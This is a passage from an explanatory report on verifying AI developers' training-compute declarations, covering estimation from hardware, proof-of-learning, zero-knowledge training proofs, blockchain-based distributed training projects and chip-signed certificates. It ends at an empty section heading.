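When a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of training data, analysts can multiply them as above. Otherwise they usually estimate compute from the hardware. The Commission had to do this when it chose the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold. One of its examples is a language model whose published description gave only 370,000 hours of H100 use. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At 30%, the estimate would have been 4.0 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

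Analysts often have less information than that. Suppose a newspaper reports that a company has a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and spent about three months training a model there. If all the chips worked on the model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total was 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If half of them were used to serve customers and the main run took 60 days at 30%, the total was 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The second total is about a quarter of the first, and the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> lies between them.

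If even the hardware is unknown, analysts can estimate the model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute they know. This is the weakest method, because it would tend to overestimate the compute of the most efficient developers.

Our World in Data, which publishes Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, says they are accurate to within a factor of two, or a factor of five for recent models whose developers disclose little. With a factor of five, a model estimated at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could have used anywhere from 10<sup>25</sup> to 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Such estimates are good enough to show how quickly training runs are growing. They could also expose a declaration that is wrong by a factor of 20, but not one that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model that used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. To detect the smaller error, a verifier would need evidence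 from the training run itself, which it could get by, for example, repeating parts of the run.

### Limits measured by perplexity

Compute may not remain the main number people want to verify. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

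Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate on the idea. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limits based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Perplexity would be easier to check than compute in one respect, because a verifier with access to a finished model can measure its perplexity again on a chosen text, but nobody can determine the FLOP total from the weights. The verifier would still have to know that the company uses this model and did not train it on the test text. A published hash of the weights would help confirm which model the company uses, provided the verifier could compare the hash with the model in use. Ruling out training on the test text requires knowing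 what data went into the training run.

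## Committing a training run to a ledger and checking samples of it

A developer that puts a FLOP total on a ledger can also publish commitments to the training run behind it. A commitment is a hash that lets others check that data the developer reveals later have not changed since the hash was published. If the commitments cover the training data, the starting weights and the results of each step, a verifier can pick steps at random and have them recomputed. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, and it is likely to expose a record with many false steps. So far, researchers have tested only parts of the method, on fairly small models.

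### Proof-of-learning

Training is easy to check in pieces because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) used this to settle disputes over who trained a model. The owner saves the weights at regular intervals during training and records which data went into each batch. A verifier later loads one saved set of weights, repeats the steps up to the next saved set and compares the results. This is usually called re-execution.

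Suppose a run takes 100,000 steps and the owner saves the weights every 1,000, dividing the record into 100 segments. Repeating five of them takes about 5% of the original compute. The verifier repeats the segments in which the weights changed most, because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who invents weights often has to make a large jump somewhere. The verifier's weights never match the saved ones exactly, since chips introduce tiny differences, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the saved weights.

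Jia and colleagues suggest that the owner sign the record and either timestamp it or publish it in a public ledger. A thief who copies the record then can't claim to have published it first. The training data can stay private as long as the owner publishes hashes of it. The hashes stop the owner from making up data later to fit the weights.

A model thief wants to fake a convincing training record for less than training would cost. A developer hiding something from a regulator is harder to stop, because it knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the original run cost. Researchers found ways to spoof early versions of proof-of-learning, so later work requires developers to use random starting weights that a verifier can check, and to commit to their data before training, when they can't yet know what weights will result.

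### Weight snapshots taken by the chips

Proof-of-learning starts with a record from the developer. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that governments wanting to enforce limits on training start with the chips instead. Software built into each chip would interrupt it at random moments, on average once every ten days, and hash the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would collect the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the developer would have to provide a transcript of the training that led to those weights, consisting of the settings, data and intermediate weights. The verifier would then test the transcript, partly by re-execution.

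Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to sample about 770 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 to have a 90% chance of catching, within a month, a run that reached twice a limit of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Smaller runs use fewer chips or less time, so catching them takes many more inspections.

Developers would not want to show a government their data and weights. Shavit proposes using a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer publishes only hashes of the transcript, loads the real data into the cluster when asked, and lets the verifier see whether the checks passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar arrangement but warns that securing it could be difficult in practice. If governments see advanced AI as a military matter, they may guard this information as closely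 as the location of nuclear weapons.

### Deriving the starting weights from the data

A transcript is good evidence only if it describes the training that took place and the developer can't find a second, equally convincing transcript for the same weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls these properties faithfulness and uniqueness, and presents a set of tests for them called proof-of-training-data.

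Uniqueness comes from the seed, the number that software normally uses to generate a run's random starting weights and the random order of its data. In proof-of-training-data, the developer hashes every item of data, joins the hashes with a short number of its own choice, and hashes the result to get the seed. If the developer later changes a single letter in one document, the seed, the starting weights and the order of the data all change, and the weights saved during the real run will not match the new order.

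The verifier can test faithfulness with little compute because a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on. If the transcript places certain documents between the fifth and sixth saved sets of weights, the model's performance on those documents should improve at the sixth. The verifier can check this on 1% of the data in each segment. Choi and colleagues estimate that this takes 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any segments the verifier decides to repeat.

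Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published models with up to 1 billion parameters. The test could detect when a developer had skipped even 5% of the data it claimed to have used in a segment. It could not detect extra data, because the verifier can't test documents it doesn't know about. But when they secretly added 5% program code to one segment, the weights changed noticeably more than in other segments, and rerunning the segment confirmed that something was wrong.

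A developer that added a modest amount of data to a few segments would still escape detection. Choi and colleagues present their tests as a first proposal, without a proof of security. The seed does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist before training starts. Their method also assumes that the verifier can see the data and the weights. The models they tested were small. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 3,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

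### What the 2026 proposal puts on the ledger

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design that puts the commitments on a public ledger and keeps the data and weights hidden from the verifier. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. Most of the design has not been built, although the researchers have measured some of its overhead.

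Before training starts, the developer publishes a single hash:

commitment = H( H(specification) ‖ R(data) ‖ R(initial weights) )

H is the hash function, R is the top hash of a Merkle tree, and ‖ means joining strings end to end. The specification describes one complete training step in machine-readable form. It lists the model's layers, the precision of its numbers, the order of the data and how chips exchange results. The specification stays secret, and only its hash goes into the commitment.

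The verifier then picks some of the committed data at random. The developer trains on it for one step and proves that the step followed the specification, which shows that the commitment describes a program that runs.

During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, that makes 756 top hashes per step, covering about 35 gigabytes of numbers. Each step's entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, as in a blockchain. At the end, the verifier signs the last hash, after which the developer cannot change any step unnoticed.

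A developer that knew in advance which steps the verifier would check could keep those honest and falsify the rest. The verifier therefore picks a secret random number before training and publishes a commitment to it. Once the training record is final, the verifier reveals the number, which determines the steps to check. The commitment prevents the verifier from switching to a different number to protect a favoured developer. Putting all these entries on a public ledger lets outsiders confirm that they appeared in the right order, though a transparency log would be enough for this.

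### Repeating a step exactly

Suppose the random number selects step 61,204. The developer loads the weights from that step, repeats the calculation on its own chips and must get exactly the results it committed to, because even the smallest difference would change the hash. Proof-of-learning could allow small differences because the verifier compared the weights directly.

Rerunning ordinary training does not give exactly the same result, because chips round after each addition and the order of additions varies. For example, suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and it loses the second 0.4 in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips do many additions at once, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes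 first.

Developers can fix the order, which makes training deterministic but slower. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, using eight H100 chips. It was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192, and would presumably be greater for longer texts. Developers also split single layers of very large models among the chips in a server. For one type of exchange between these chips, the settings that give repeatable results reduce the data rate by at least 64%. The proposal relies on new software to avoid that loss.

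The developer also has to keep the weights. One snapshot of a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 810 gigabytes, so the last 100 steps take 81 terabytes, a modest amount for a large data centre. Keeping every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81,000 terabytes. If the run lasts 68 days and the developer keeps only the last 100 steps, the verifier has about an hour and forty minutes to request a step before the developer deletes it. The developer could instead keep one snapshot for every 1,000 steps and recompute the steps in between when asked. This would also take 81 terabytes, plus some information about the state of the training software, and the developer would have to repeat about 500 steps per request on average.

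### From the repeated step to a proof

Most of the work in training consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. In a toy model, one output might come from the inputs 2 and 3 and the weights 4 and 5:

2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23

The developer runs a public checking program on all five numbers. The program uses Merkle proofs to confirm that 2 and 3 belong to the committed inputs, 4 and 5 to the committed weights, and 23 to the committed outputs. It then checks that 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The software around it produces a zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly and found no errors. The verifier can check this proof in a fraction of a second and never sees the five numbers.

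In Llama 3.1 405B, a typical sum of this kind has 16,384 terms, and each step involves an enormous number of sums, so the program checks a random sample, usually 4,605 outputs from each large multiplication. If at least 1% of the outputs are wrong, the chance that the sample includes none of the wrong ones is less than 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Sampling reduces the number of constraints, the equations that the proof has to satisfy, from about 5.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> per step to 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

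The same proofs can enforce a limit on compute. The developer adds a maximum, such as 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, to its first commitment. The program calculates the number of operations in each step from the specification and keeps a running total. It cannot produce a valid proof for a step that takes the total over the maximum. If Llama 3.1's 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP were spread evenly over 100,000 steps, the run would exceed that limit after about 26,000 steps.

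### How many steps to check

If a fraction f of the steps in a record is false and the verifier checks s steps at random, each check misses with probability 1 − f. The chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>s</sup>

For f = 1% and s = 300, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. The result hardly depends on the length of the run, so 300 checks work about as well for a million steps as for 100,000.

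| Share of steps that are false | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Sampling is therefore more likely to catch widespread falsification than a single bad step. If a developer falsifies one of 100,000 steps, checking 300 of them has a 0.3% chance of finding it.

Sampling suits compute declarations quite well because a developer can't hide much compute in a few steps. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but declares 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, having trained on two and a half times as much data as it committed to. Then 60% of its training data is missing from the commitment. A check that compares a step's input with the committed data would miss this 40% of the time, and the probability that five such checks all miss it is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1%.

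The formula holds only if checking a false step always reveals that it is false. Checking a whole step takes a lot of computation, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would mostly check single operations. Suppose a developer falsifies one of the 126 layers in 1% of the steps. A check of a random layer in a random step has one chance in 12,600 of finding a false result, and 10,000 such checks have only about a 55% chance of finding at least one.

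Honest developers can fail checks too. Chips occasionally make silent errors, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would contain between 100 and 1,000. If each error spoiled a different step of a 100,000-step run, 0.1% to 1% of the steps would not repeat correctly. By the same formula, 300 checks would have a 26% to 95% chance of finding at least one of these steps. A verifier would need a way to distinguish faults from cheating, which the proposal lists as an unsolved problem.

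### What the checks cannot detect

All the hashes in the record come from the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that without an outside witness, a developer could commit a consistent record of a computation that never happened. Suppose a cluster of 16,000 chips spends two months training a large undeclared model, while the developer publishes hashes that describe a smaller, permitted run on the same cluster. The developer can't use random numbers, because sampled steps have to pass the arithmetic checks. But it could prepare consistent numbers on other machines, and these would pass because the checks only compare the developer's numbers with one another.

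The proposal therefore needs a device on the network cables that hashes the data passing between servers. A proof would then have to match a record that the developer did not write. The device would not record data passing between chips inside the same server.

Sampling also cannot reveal a run that the developer never committed. If the recorded run is honest, the share of false steps is zero, and the formula gives 1 − 1<sup>s</sup> = 0, however many steps the verifier checks. Shavit encouraged companies to publish hashed transcripts voluntarily, to show that the method works and to start an industry standard, but acknowledged that doing so would not prove they had no undisclosed models.

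A developer could also hide compute in the initial weights. It could train a model in secret for months, commit the result as the "initial weights" of a short declared run, and start the running total at zero. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the initial weights from the seed. The 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fixes the initial weights in the commitment but leaves proof of their origin to a later version. Until then, a valid proof would cover only the compute used after the commitment.

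### What it would cost

The proposal gives its costs for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million. Only the first figure below comes from measuring training itself, on a much smaller model.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured with 7 billion parameters on eight chips, then applied to 405 billion |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for improved software; an existing version adds 1.6–3.3% |
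| Storing 100 weight snapshots | 81 terabytes, under 0.1% of the budget | Calculated from the size of the model |
| Proofs for about 10,600 checks | $326,000, or 0.33% | Estimate |
| Total | About 2–10% | Estimate |
| Time to a proof of concept ready for use | About 36 months | Estimate |

Nearly all the checks in this plan are small. Proving a single operation would take about 20 seconds on 1,024 chips and cost $12, while proving a whole step would take seven hours and cost $14,000. The plan includes checks of only ten whole steps. Checking 300 whole steps would cost $4.2 million and add about four percentage points to the total.

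Earlier estimates were much less encouraging. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a report by Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), that puts the cost of proving a run at roughly 500,000 times the cost of training, so proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Current systems for proving whole computations are also slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. One reason is that these proofs use exact whole numbers, which AI chips handle much less efficiently than the rounded numbers used in training.

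The new design's overhead is 2–10% rather than 500,000-fold partly because the verifier gets a weaker guarantee. The design saves computation by letting the chips do the calculation and using the proof only to check the results. But it also leaves most of the run unproved and accepts a small chance of missing a false record. By the proposal's figures, proving all 100,000 steps, even with sampling inside each step, would cost $1.4 billion, which is 14 times the training budget but still far below 500,000 times.

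### What the design does not cover yet

The proposal applies to the main training run of models that use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover the many recent mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network. Each token's route is computed during the run, so the specification can't fix it in advance, and the record would need an extra commitment for each routing choice.

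The method also does not cover reinforcement learning. To include it, the developer would have to commit to the random numbers used to generate the model's attempts and prove that the attempts followed from those numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can grade the answers without a second model. For now, a proof of the main run would cover only part of an EU compute declaration.

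The third gap is training across several sites. The design needs a trusted observer on every connection between servers, but different companies may control different parts of a long-distance network.

The proposal lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is the backward pass, the part of each step that works out how to adjust the weights. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model using the same rounded arithmetic as the chips. The first target is a model with a million parameters, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that failure there would require a redesign. In October 2026, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still described proving every backward pass of a large language model as impractical with current techniques. The title's claim that verification "is possible" is therefore an argument about feasibility. The 36-month estimate, which points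 to mid-2029, depends on solving problems that may be harder than expected.

### Proving a model's perplexity

Liang and colleagues avoid the backward pass by proving how well the finished model predicts text. After the developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses a set of texts. The developer runs the model on them and proves how well it predicted each next token, without revealing the weights. Anyone can calculate the model's perplexity from the result.

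This would help with limits based on perplexity, such as the ones OpenAI has suggested, because a developer can't adjust the committed weights to suit texts it hasn't seen. The amount of computation needed for the proof does not depend on the length of the training run. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Those timings leave out some parts of the full calculation.

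The auditor would still have to confirm that the developer uses the committed model and that the texts were not in its training data. The proof also doesn't show how the developer trained the model, and two models with the same perplexity may have taken very different amounts of compute to train.

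## AI training projects that already write to public ledgers

Several projects already use blockchains to coordinate AI training among people who don't know or trust one another. These projects have to check a stranger's work before using or paying for it, which is part of what a verifier of compute declarations would have to do. Their largest training run took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly one twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

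In an ordinary data centre, chips exchange results over fast cables at every training step. Home and office internet connections are far too slow for that, so in distributed training each participant trains its own copy of the model for a while, compresses the changes to the weights and sends them to the others. Everybody averages the changes and starts the next round from the same weights.

### Covenant-72B

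*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that anyone could help train without approval. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. A round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging results.

Covenant AI ran the project on Bittensor, a blockchain with its own currency, TAO, but most of the data stayed off the blockchain. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe the checking system, Gauntlet, in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They first used it on a smaller model. Participants upload their changes to the model to cloud storage and post on the blockchain the keys for reading them. Validators check the changes and post scores on the blockchain, and these scores determine the participants' pay.

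A validator scores a participant by measuring how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after applying that participant's changes. Copying another participant's upload would also improve the model, so Gauntlet assigns each participant its own training data. A participant who trained on that data should improve the model's predictions on it more than on other text. The validator also runs checks that need less computation, for late uploads, wrong formats and outdated copies of the model. Each failure cuts one part of the score by a quarter, so five failures in a row leave about 24% of that part. Participants with low scores earn less, and other participants stop including their work in the average.

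By the usual formula, training 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens takes

6 × 72 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

The project published enough about the run for outsiders to check this against the hardware. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, and the average round used work from 16.9 participants, so the run needed about 5,500 rounds. If each participant had eight chips, every chip had to sustain about 5.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. That is just over half the peak speed of an H100 and plausible for the newer, faster B200.

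However, the total covers only the work that went into the model. On average, 24.4 participants submitted results in each round, and the validators left out the results of about seven. If those seven had also done a full share of training, the network would have used about 6.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, since Gauntlet rejects some uploads for suspected copying.

The blockchain also shows that at least 70 accounts contributed. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because accounts can change hands. But one person can register several accounts, so there may have been fewer than 70 people.

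### Who controls Bittensor

Validators must put up a stake, currency that they can lose for dishonest or faulty work. In the version of Gauntlet that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, the validator with the largest stake chose whose work to include and supplied the reference copy of the model. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of nearly two years of network-wide data, found that stake strongly predicted earnings, while the network rewarded good performance only weakly. *PoGO* (2025), which proposes a different way to verify training on a blockchain, warns that dishonest participants could coordinate to manipulate Bittensor's ratings.

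Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a supposedly decentralised network (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Steeves denied one of the main allegations, that he had suspended payments to the project, and said he had no power to do so (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*). Outsiders who read the record also need to know who can influence it, as with SETAM's four servers.

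### INTELLECT-2 and Psyche

The AI company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, using distributed reinforcement learning. Contributors' machines generated attempts at tasks, and other machines used those attempts to adjust the model's weights. A contributor could save money by secretly generating attempts with a smaller model. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release*, a method called TOPLOC checked for this.

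TOPLOC makes a compact fingerprint of the intermediate numbers that a model computes while generating text. Unlike an ordinary hash, the fingerprint tolerates small rounding differences between chips. A validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. This is faster than generating the text, because the validator can process many tokens at once. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 32 kilobytes for a 4,000-token answer.

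A valid fingerprint is good evidence that a particular model produced a particular answer. It does not cover the later step in which the weights change, or show how many other answers a contributor generated and threw away.

Prime Intellect has since added a more conventional business. Sacra's *prime intellect* reports that by October 2026 customers could train models on chips the company manages and pay by the hour.

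Nous Research, another AI developer, built the Psyche network on the Solana blockchain. The company's *Democratizing AI* describes a program on the blockchain that stores the list of participants and basic facts about the training run, supplies random numbers for assigning data, and moves them from one stage to the next. Randomly chosen participants act as witnesses and report which results have arrived. If a participant stops responding, the program removes it and others train on its data.

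These reports show that somebody sent a result, but the result could still be wrong. Psyche's developers wanted to give some work to two participants and compare their results. Honest results differ slightly, so the comparison has to allow some difference. A strict limit would reject honest work, while a loose one would let an attacker gradually influence the model. When Nous Research introduced Psyche, it called practical verification an open problem.

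Psyche's first large model, Consilience, has 40 billion parameters. The plan was to train it on 20 trillion tokens, which would have taken 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on only 1.2 trillion. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* later announced a move to training several models in parallel, including one based on an existing model with 36 billion parameters.

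| Run | Who could take part | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's earlier model | Approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| Consilience, as tested | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with the hardware | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
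| Llama 3.1 405B, for comparison | Meta only | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

The table leaves out INTELLECT-2 because its total compute also depends on how many attempts the contributors generated. Llama 3.1 took about 80 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

### A dispute in Verde

Gauntlet tests whether a contribution is useful, while Verde, a method from the company Gensyn, checks whether a provider did exactly the computation a client ordered. The client gives the same job to at least two providers and accepts the results if they match. If they differ, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the whole job (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, *Verde*, 2025).

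Suppose providers A and B each train a model for 8,000 steps and report different final weights, because B cheated at step 5,213. The dispute could then go as follows:

1. Both providers send hashes of the states they saved every 400 steps. The hashes match at step 5,200 and differ at step 5,600.
2. Both rerun those 400 steps and send a hash for every twentieth step. The hashes match at step 5,200 and differ at step 5,220.
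3. Both rerun those 20 steps and send a hash for each one. The hashes match at step 5,212 and differ at step 5,213.
4. Both rerun step 5,213 and send a hash for each operation in it, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The first 841 hashes match, and the next pair differs.
5. The referee asks both providers for the details of operation 842. They name the same operation and the same inputs but give different outputs.
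6. The referee obtains the inputs, performs the operation and rejects B's result.

Each provider has rerun 421 steps, or about 5% of the job, and the referee has calculated a single operation. B also can't change its claims between rounds. The hash for each step is the root of a Merkle tree that contains all the operations in that step, so the list B sends in round 4 has to match the hash it sent in round 3.

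The referee can settle some disputes without any calculation. If the providers name different operations, the referee looks at the client's instructions. If they name different inputs, the referee asks for a Merkle proof that the input belongs to the weights both providers had agreed on, or checks which earlier operation produced it.

Verde needs honest providers to get identical results even on different types of chip, so Gensyn wrote software that performs additions in a fixed order. This causes a much larger slowdown than the 1.6% to 8.2% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on identical chips. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on one type of Nvidia chip and 374% longer on a less powerful one. The largest test, light fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters, took 126% longer. The software also worked only with one chip per provider and 32-bit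 numbers, whereas large runs use thousands of chips and usually less precise numbers.

The method's guarantee holds only if at least one provider is honest. If A and B submit the same false result, there is no dispute and nobody checks it. Arun and colleagues therefore say that clients need providers who are unlikely to collude, and that providers need to be paid for taking part in disputes.

Verde can work without a ledger, since the client can be the referee. A program on a blockchain could also be the referee, but Arun and colleagues left this to future work, partly because Ethereum's software has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

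### Repeating the whole run

*Proof of Training* (Krzywiecki and Wechta, 2025) proposes making training part of the blockchain. Record-keepers would train models for paying clients instead of solving Bitcoin's puzzles. The client would publish the model's design, the data and the random seed, deposit a fee, and state how many confirmations it wants. Record-keepers would then repeat each stage of the training and record their confirmations on the blockchain.

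Record-keepers could try to collect the fee by copying somebody else's finished weights. To prevent this, each has to hash the model's errors on the individual training examples. Training software normally averages these errors and discards them, and nobody can work them out from the weights alone. A matching hash is therefore evidence that the record-keeper did the training.

This approach would be thorough but hardly practical for a regulator. Ten confirmations take ten times the compute of a single run, or 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in total for Llama 3.1. The developer would also have to publish its training data and let competitors download the weights after every stage.

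### Signed records of a company's training jobs

Other systems produce records for companies that train models in the ordinary way. EQTY Lab, for example, offers hardware-attested certificates for AI jobs and posts them to a ledger. Like any ledger entry, a certificate is evidence only about the job it describes.

In AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University, a platform rather than a chip signs the record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) calls this record an AI bill of materials, by analogy with a manufacturer's list of parts. A developer uploads a model, data and settings. The platform trains the model, hashes the data and the finished model, notes the software and settings it used, and signs the record. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether somebody has changed the files.

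Vandendriessche and colleagues timed the prototype on a computer with one Nvidia RTX 3060, a graphics chip sold mainly for gaming. The jobs took between 13 and 231 seconds, and producing the record added about 0.4 seconds to each, or 3% of the shortest job and less than 0.2% of the longest. The platform handled only simple models that use tables or images to sort items into categories or predict a number. The experiment did not include large language models.

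The longer jobs in this test repeated the training more times but did not produce larger files. Larger files would take longer to hash, but probably not enough to matter. Arun and colleagues hashed the weights and optimiser state of a model with 8 billion parameters in about 15 seconds. At that speed, hashing an 810-gigabyte snapshot of Llama 3.1 would take about two minutes, in a training run that lasts months.

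A bigger obstacle is that AIBoMGen does not let developers run their own code, because they could use it to falsify the record. AI companies constantly change their training code and would be unlikely to accept this restriction for their most advanced models. The prototype also does not use a public ledger, although Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding a transparency log. At present, users have to trust the platform and the security of its signing key.

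### Why auditing a developer is harder

Participants in a training network are paid for work visible to the network, so they lose money if they leave something out. The checks are therefore designed to catch people who claim more work than they did. A regulator needs to catch developers who claim less, because those near a legal threshold have a reason to underreport.

In Gauntlet's first run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the standard software processed about 400,000 tokens per participant per round. With 15 participants counted in each of 20,000 rounds, that comes to about 8.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. But participants were free to process more data, and those who did tended to get better scores. The extra computing benefited the network and there was no need to measure it, but an auditor would consider it undeclared compute.

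The networks also have instructions to check the work against. A Verde client chooses the model, the data and the number of steps, and the referee can compare every answer with those instructions. A developer that trains its own model writes the instructions itself and usually keeps them secret. No second provider repeats the developer's training, so nobody can start a dispute.

An auditor could borrow some of these methods once a developer has declared a run and agreed to checks. Verde's method for narrowing down a disagreement would help if the developer and the verifier got different results for the same segment of training. TOPLOC could help check which model generated a set of synthetic data.

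Developers that rent their chips, rather than owning a data centre, are a partial exception. The cloud company wants to be paid for every hour, so it has its own reason to keep a complete record of what the developer used.

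## Measuring compute without relying on the developer

A developer that owns its data centre has no cloud company tracking its computing hours, so a ledger needs another independent source of data. The AI chips could sign records of what they ran, or devices on the network cables could record the data passing between machines. Parts of both technologies exist, but neither is ready to catch a developer or state determined to cheat.

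Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists both among six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. It calls the six "layers" because each could in principle be sufficient on its own, so one would still work if another failed.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Statements signed by the AI chips | Gives the fullest view of what a chip ran | Chips may have flaws or backdoors, and replacing them is expensive |
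| Network taps | Data copied from the cables between machines | Operators could add them to existing chips | Nobody can yet reliably work out the whole job from the traffic |
| Analog sensors | Power draw and other physical measurements | Operators could add them to existing chips | Measurements are imprecise, and someone must also rerun samples of the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report violations | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
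| Interviews | Employees who answer inspectors' questions | Could start soon | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying by other states | Needs no cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones, because tampering with a chip or a tap usually takes several people, any of whom might reveal it. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

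### Certificates signed by a chip

Certificates depend on secure boot, a feature that makes a chip check its software before running it. A small program built into the chip verifies the digital signature on the next piece of software, which verifies the one after it, and so on. The chip also hashes each piece and signs the hashes with a private key that the chip's owner can't read. A verifier checks that signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, a chip with that key started with the approved software.

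The approved software could then report on the chip's work. For a training run, the procedure that Baker and colleagues outline would go roughly like this:

1. The developer loads the job and declares whether it is training or inference, which means running a finished model.
2. The developer also declares which parts of the memory will hold the weights and the data.
3. The approved software checks these claims against the code and the movement of data. In training, for example, the chips regularly combine their results to update the weights.
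4. The chip signs a certificate saying which code and data produced the finished weights, and how many chip-hours the job took.

The developer could then put the certificate, or its hash, on a ledger. Step 3 is still a research problem, because a developer could disguise weights as ordinary data.

Chip-hours also don't determine the FLOP total. If the certificates total 5 million H100 hours, the run took 7.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation and 1.07 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 60%, and the EU's threshold lies between the two. Chips have performance counters that could narrow this range, provided the verifier trusts the manufacturer.

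### Certificates that go missing

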